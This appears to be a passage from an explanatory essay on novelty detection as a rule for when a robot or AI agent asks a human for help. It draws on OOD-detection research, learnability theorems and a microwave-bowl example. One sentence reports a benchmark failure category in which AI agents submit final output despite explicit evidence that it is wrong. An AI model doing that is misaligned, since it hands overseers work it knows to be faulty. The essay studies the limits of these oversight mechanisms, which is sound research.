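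Exact matches are rare, but near matches impose nearly the same limit. If d is the total variation distance between the outputs for familiar bowls and the outputs for new ones, the reasoning behind the earlier coverage bound gives

share of new bowls that trigger a question ≤ share of familiar bowls that trigger one + d

If d = 0.10 and the robot asks about 5 percent of familiar bowls, it asks about no more than 15 percent of the new ones.

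Feature overlap, described earlier, is the same problem for rules that use a network's internal features. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much this matters by fitting a linear classifier to separate the features of familiar and unfamiliar photographs in networks trained on ImageNet. The classifier learns from unfamiliar examples, which a working detector doesn't have, so it stands in for the best that any feature-based detector could do. In a hard test with new classes, it fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC even for the largest network, which had been pretrained on internet-scale data. The paper calls this shortfall irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a nonlinear classifier might separate some features that a linear one cannot.

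A smaller network learned to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95 percent accuracy. Its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, because the training task had never required a feature that distinguishes the two. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 53.7 percent, close to guessing.

The narrow argument no longer applies once the rule uses information that is not in the model's output. If the robot also weighs the bowl, it can make different decisions for the steel and ceramic bowls even when the planner's confidences are identical.

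### A coin in the wrong place

Even when the information is available, a detector may give it too little weight. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates both problems with an experiment in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level, so the agent learned to head right. In the test levels the coin could be anywhere, and the agent tended to run past it. At any step the agent could take its next move from an expert agent trained on the test levels, and the researchers compared rules for when it should.

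Rules based on the agent's uncertainty about its next move improved its results, but they mostly triggered at the right-hand wall, after the agent had already missed the coin, and rarely at the coin. An anomaly detector worked better on the agent's internal features than on the raw game images, but neither version beat a rule that asked for help at random.

To find out whether a better rule was possible, Trinh and colleagues trained two rules directly on the test levels, which a real designer could not do. Both performed far better than requesting help at random. The rule given raw images triggered help requests 11.4 percent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The rule given the agent's features triggered them 6.1 percent of the time with the coin present and 13.4 percent without it, mostly near ledges.

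Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's features do not represent the coin at all, which would make this a case of the narrow argument. The inference is plausible but not certain, because the coin was often on a ledge. A rule of asking near ledges could therefore do well without using information about the coin, even if the features contained some.

The raw images showed the coin, yet the anomaly detector that received them barely outperformed the uncertainty rules. The researchers suggest this is because the coin covers very few pixels compared with the background, the ground and the monsters. If so, the detector had the information it needed, but nothing made it give the coin more weight than the scenery. The broad argument is about this weighting problem.

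### The metallic glaze and the purple bowl

The broad argument is that any detector must contain knowledge of which differences matter, which is the understanding the agent lacked. Two more bowls show why this requirement is hard to avoid. One is ceramic with a metallic glaze. It looks much like the other bowls in the cupboard, but the metal can spark in a microwave. The other is microwave-safe plastic in a shade of purple that no training bowl had.

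Suppose a detector measures color and surface sheen, each in standard deviations from the average training bowl, and adds the squares:

| Bowl | Color | Sheen | Squared distance | Safe to heat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White ceramic | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Ceramic with metallic glaze | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | No |
| Purple plastic | 6 | 0.5 | 36.25 | Yes |

With a limit of 9, the robot asks about the purple bowl and heats the metallic one. No value of the limit makes it ask only about the metallic bowl.

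An engineer could fix this by multiplying the squared sheen by 100 and the squared color by 0. The distances become 25, 225 and 25, and a limit of 200 sorts all three bowls correctly. If sheen follows a normal distribution, the robot would also ask about roughly 16 percent of ordinary bowls, because their sheen varies too. But the engineer would choose these weights because he or she knows that metal sparks in a microwave and purple dye does not. The weights also depend on the task, since color matters much more than sheen if the person wants a bowl that matches the white plates.

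Counting every possible difference equally does not avoid the choice. Suppose there are three bowls, and each group of them defines a property that its members have and the others lack. There are eight such groups, including the empty one and the group of all three. Any two bowls agree on four of these properties and differ on the other four, so every pair is equally different. One bowl can be closer to another than to the third only after someone has decided that some properties count more.

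Li and colleagues measured how much this ignorance worsens detection in real networks. When they restricted the Mahalanobis distance to the feature directions that best separated familiar images from a particular unfamiliar collection, the AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But the 32 directions that helped most with one collection of new classes made the detector worse at recognizing textures and photographs of wildlife as unfamiliar. An engineer would therefore need to know what kind of novelty to expect before choosing the directions.

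Training on examples of novelty leads to the same difficulty. In another test, a network learned to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It correctly assigned bottles and cans to "anything else", since these resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

### Authors who come close to the broad argument

Trinh and colleagues come closest to the broad argument. They write that a help rule added to a trained agent without supervision will be fundamentally limited unless the agent has a comprehensive representation of its environment. Their claim concerns what the agent represents and doesn't require it to know what to do with a misplaced coin.

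The *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (2018), from the US defense research agency DARPA, proposes a common-sense service that other AI systems could use, partly to check whether a system's actions are reasonable and safe, especially in novel situations. This would put the understanding in the monitor, where the broad argument implies it belongs, but the paper does not claim that a simpler monitor must fail.

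*NovPhy* (2023), a set of physical reasoning tests, reports that a later DARPA program counts a situation as novel if it violates explicit or implicit assumptions in the agent's model of the world. This definition distinguishes the two bowls well, because the metallic glaze violates the assumption that ceramic bowls are safe to heat, while the purple bowl violates no assumption unless the agent's model restricts the colors of bowls. But the definition also makes novelty harder to detect, because nobody has written down the implicit assumptions for software to check.

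### Why low probability is not enough

Estimating how probable the whole input is might avoid the need to choose features. A generative model learns the probability density of its training inputs, and the robot could ask for help whenever a new input has low density. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) found that these densities alone could not identify inputs like the training data. The models seemed to capture low-level statistics more than meaning.

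Better models would not solve the whole problem. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that it remains even when the estimated density is exactly right, because density depends on how one describes an object. If z = f(x) is another description of a single measurement x, and each value of one corresponds to exactly one value of the other, then

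density of z = density of x / |f′(x)|

For example, suppose the density of bowls is 0.08 per centimeter at a diameter of 20 centimeters and 0.04 at 8 centimeters. By diameter, the small bowl is more unusual. The area of a bowl's opening, πx²/4, contains the same information as its diameter x. Dividing each density by the derivative of the area, πx/2, gives about 0.0025 per square centimeter for the large bowl and 0.0032 for the small one, so by area the large bowl is more unusual.

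Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of description can produce almost any ranking of densities. If objects are described by at least two measurements, the change can even swap the densities of an ordinary object and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. In their example image, most pixels are near-black, a few are white, and a few are a particular dark gray. A person would pick out the white pixels, but a density-based detector flags only the dark gray ones. The white pixels fall within such a narrow range of colors that their density equals that of the black ones, while the dark gray pixels have about a tenth of that density.

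A ratio of two densities does not depend on how the inputs are described, because the factor |f′(x)| cancels. The detector divides the density of x among novel inputs by its density among familiar ones, similar to the weights in weighted conformal prediction. This requires guessing how novel inputs are distributed, even though the detector is supposed to find those inputs.

Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with two bell curves, both with a standard deviation of 1. Familiar inputs center on 0 and new ones on 2. The values 3 and −3 have the same density among familiar inputs, so a perfect density model gives them the same score. Yet 3 is about 55 times as likely among new inputs as among familiar ones, while −3 is about 3,000 times less likely. Flagging low-density inputs gives an AUROC of 85.5 percent, and flagging high values gives 92.1 percent. The second detector does better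 because its designer knew which side the new inputs would fall on.

### What learning theory rules out

According to the abstract of *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2022), no algorithm is guaranteed to detect unseen categories under general assumptions. Learning theory explains why such a guarantee is hard to obtain. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that no algorithm can learn to detect novelty from familiar examples alone if it must succeed for every possible pairing of a familiar and a novel distribution. Success here means that the algorithm's error approaches the lowest achievable error as examples accumulate.

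In the extreme case, new and familiar bowls look identical, and a share α of the bowls in use are new. The best rule is to accept every bowl if α is 0.1 and to question every bowl if α is 0.9, and either way it is wrong 10 percent of the time. But the familiar examples contain no information about α, so the algorithm must use the same rule in both cases. If it accepts every bowl, it is wrong 90 percent of the time when α is 0.9. A milder form of this conflict arises when the appearances of new and familiar bowls only partly overlap.

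Detection can be impossible to learn even when familiar and novel inputs never overlap. Fang and colleagues proved this for rules of limited complexity that can accept infinitely many inputs, under a mild further condition. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, removed the limit on complexity. They also let the number of examples needed vary without bound from one pairing of familiar and novel inputs to another. Learning was still impossible in general, because infinitely many pairings fit any finite set of examples. For example, a new kind of bowl could lie in any gap between the bowls the engineer has collected.

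Choosing a better threshold would not remove the difficulty either. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), an extended version of Fang and colleagues' paper, proves corresponding results for AUROC, which depends only on how a detector ranks inputs.

The positive results depend on assumptions about the world. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that detection becomes learnable if every novel input lies more than a fixed distance τ from every familiar one. Their general procedure then reduces to accepting any input within τ of some example and flagging the rest. This rule flags every novel input, and false alarms become rarer as examples accumulate. With τ = 0.5 millimeters and example bowls with rims of 4.6, 5.0 and 5.3 millimeters, the robot accepts rims from 4.1 to 5.8 millimeters, so it asks about a steel bowl with a 3-millimeter rim.

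Someone must still choose a measurement in which the gap exists. Adding many measurements in the hope that one will be relevant increases the number of examples needed for coverage. If each measurement has a range of 10τ, one example in each of 10 intervals covers a single measurement. Three measurements divide the space into 1,000 boxes and twenty divide it into 10²⁰, although real objects would occupy only a small fraction of them.

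Fang and colleagues showed that, for a finite number of familiar distributions, novelty detection can be learned if and only if a single rule is nearly optimal both on the familiar inputs and against every novel distribution that might accompany them. This condition can hold when familiar and novel images clearly differ in subject and style. It fails for any rule based on appearance if the possible novelties include steel bowls that look exactly like the familiar ceramic ones. Fang and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

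These theorems concern the worst case in a class of possibilities, so they do not predict how often a particular robot will miss a steel bowl. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do reasonably well because real data have helpful properties, such as gaps between familiar and new inputs.

### Detecting the absence of the familiar

The familiarity hypothesis is a more concrete explanation of why detectors work without information about what is new. According to this hypothesis, detectors based on a classifier's raw outputs respond mainly to the absence of familiar features, not to the presence of novel ones. An unfamiliar object activates fewer familiar features, as in Pearce and colleagues' account of networks as filters, so the highest raw output is lower.

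If the hypothesis is right, such detectors should fail in predictable cases. A towel over half of a ceramic bowl hides familiar features, so the robot asks a needless question. A strange object beside an ordinary plate can go undetected because the plate supplies enough familiar features for the whole image. The bowl with the metallic glaze has nearly all the features of an ordinary bowl, and the network may not represent the few new ones. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap", in which a network confidently classifies an object from a new category as a similar known one.

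Li and colleagues' tests of 14 image networks are consistent with this. Detectors based on the networks' outputs, set to accept 95 percent of familiar images, also accepted more than 60 percent of unfamiliar ones on average. On photographs of striped textures, the detectors did no better than chance. They made the opposite error on familiar photographs that showed several objects, where the networks were often unsure which label to choose. The detectors separated these photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 60 percent.

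Failing to detect a difference is not always a problem, because an input from a new source may not require a different response. Li and colleagues trained a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then gave it sentence pairs from a different collection. More than 95 percent of the new pairs passed as familiar. But the new pairs involved the same kind of question, so the model may have answered many of them correctly.

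### Noticing with less knowledge

A person who has never heard of microwave ovens can still see that one bowl is unlike the others on the shelf. To ask for help, the robot needs only to judge that something is different, without knowing what the difference implies. *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021) similarly describes people as doing much of their daily routine without thinking and turning to common sense when something unusual happens. If that is right, some simpler process may detect the unusual event before common sense is used.

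The distance rule in Garov and Chaudhuri's setting supports this reply. The rule contains no information about steel or microwaves, but the robot still asks about the bowl with the thin rim. So the broad argument is wrong if it means that a detector needs everything the planner would need to act correctly.

The reply works for objects that stand out in some quantity the robot measures. It does not help with the metallic glaze, whose sheen is within the ordinary range, and it does not prevent questions about the purple bowl. CoinRun's raw-image detector shows that noticing novelty may achieve little when most of the variation in the input is irrelevant.

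The robot must also act on what it notices. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which tests whether AI agents know when to ask for help, includes a failure category for agents that submit their final output despite explicit evidence that it is wrong. A better novelty signal would not help such an agent unless a separate rule forced it to stop.

### A second source of information

A second detector can catch what the first one misses, but the benefit depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Say that each misses 20 percent of dangerous bowls. If their misses are independent, both fail on 0.20 × 0.20 = 4 percent. If they always miss the same bowls, the second adds nothing and 20 percent still get through. With a correlation of 0.75 between the misses, the share is

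0.20 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16

or 16 percent, so the second detector removes only a fifth of the original misses.

Detectors built on the same network are likely to share errors. Li and colleagues added a confidence score to a feature distance and found that the combination helped with some networks and datasets, but not consistently. An established hybrid method did no better. When the network gives a new object the same features as a familiar one, both parts of the hybrid fail.

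Ensembles and Bayesian methods have a related weakness. As the number of familiar examples grows, fewer models fit them, and those models disagree less about new objects even though the objects are no less novel. Li and colleagues showed this with a Bayesian final layer that classified airplanes, dogs and trucks, which became worse at detecting other objects when given more training data.

A metal sensor in the robot's gripper would be a better second source because it does not depend on the camera, so a glaze that hides steel from every vision model might not affect it. The narrow argument no longer applies, since the help rule now receives a reading that is not in the planner's output. The broad argument still partly applies, because the engineer chose a metal sensor over a color meter knowing that metal is dangerous in a microwave, and the robot benefits from that understanding.

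A second AI model could also supply such knowledge, as the DARPA proposal suggested. But like LAP's feasibility check, it could flag the plan only if its input revealed the steel.

### Accepting false alarms

Nearly every real scene is new in some respect, such as the light, the pattern on a towel or the arrangement of the cups, so a robot that asks about anything unusual, as a cautious designer might want, would often ask needless questions. If a detector monitors 50 independent attributes and each falls outside its usual range 1 percent of the time, the robot asks in about 40 percent of ordinary scenes, and with 300 attributes it asks in 95 percent.

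The designer could reduce the number of questions by widening the usual range for each attribute. With 50 attributes, limiting questions to 5 percent of ordinary scenes means each attribute may trigger one only about 0.1 percent of the time. For a normally distributed measurement, this moves the limit from 2.6 standard deviations to 3.3, so the robot no longer asks about an object that is 3 standard deviations from average in the one attribute that matters. Monitoring more attributes makes the detector less sensitive to each of them, unless someone knows which ones to favor.

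Even a good detector produces mostly needless questions when danger is rare. If 1 scene in 1,000 is dangerous, and the robot asks in 80 percent of dangerous scenes and 5 percent of safe ones, then in 10,000 scenes it asks 8 useful questions and about 500 needless ones. KnowNo's guarantee assumes that a person answers every question correctly, but someone who has approved 60 harmless bowls in a row may not look closely at the next one.

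The random rule's success in CoinRun may not justify relying on frequent questions without a detector. Trinh and colleagues suspect that the rule worked because the expert's guidance came early, before the agent had gone wrong, and a level offers many moments at which guidance helps. Heating the steel bowl is a single decision, so a robot that asks at random in 10 percent of cases will ask about roughly 10 percent of such bowls.

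Training a model to be uncertain can also make it less accurate. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier to be uncertain about a large set of unrelated photographs. It became better at detecting most new kinds of image, but its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by over 10 percent. They point out that engineers usually want a model to give the same answer despite harmless changes, which conflicts with using its output to detect those changes. For example, a good planner should treat the purple bowl like any other bowl, which makes its output less useful for detecting that the bowl is new.

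### How much understanding is enough

A designer can tolerate false alarms more easily when they concern a specific danger. The rule "ask before heating anything that contains metal" requires only one fact about microwaves and one suitable sensor. The robot then asks about the glazed steel bowl, the metallic glaze if the sensor is sensitive enough, and a fork left in the soup, but heats the purple bowl without asking. The designer needs far less knowledge to write this rule than a planner needs to run a kitchen, and does not have to foresee every kind of metal object.

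The same robot would heat a sealed glass jar, which contains no metal but can burst. Preventing that takes another fact and another way of checking. A designer can do this for every hazard someone has thought of, and the broad argument doesn't rule that out. The argument does apply to a detector meant to catch every harmful novelty, including those nobody anticipated, without flagging the harmless ones. Such a detector would need to distinguish harmful from harmless differences in general, which for a kitchen robot is a large part of understanding kitchens.
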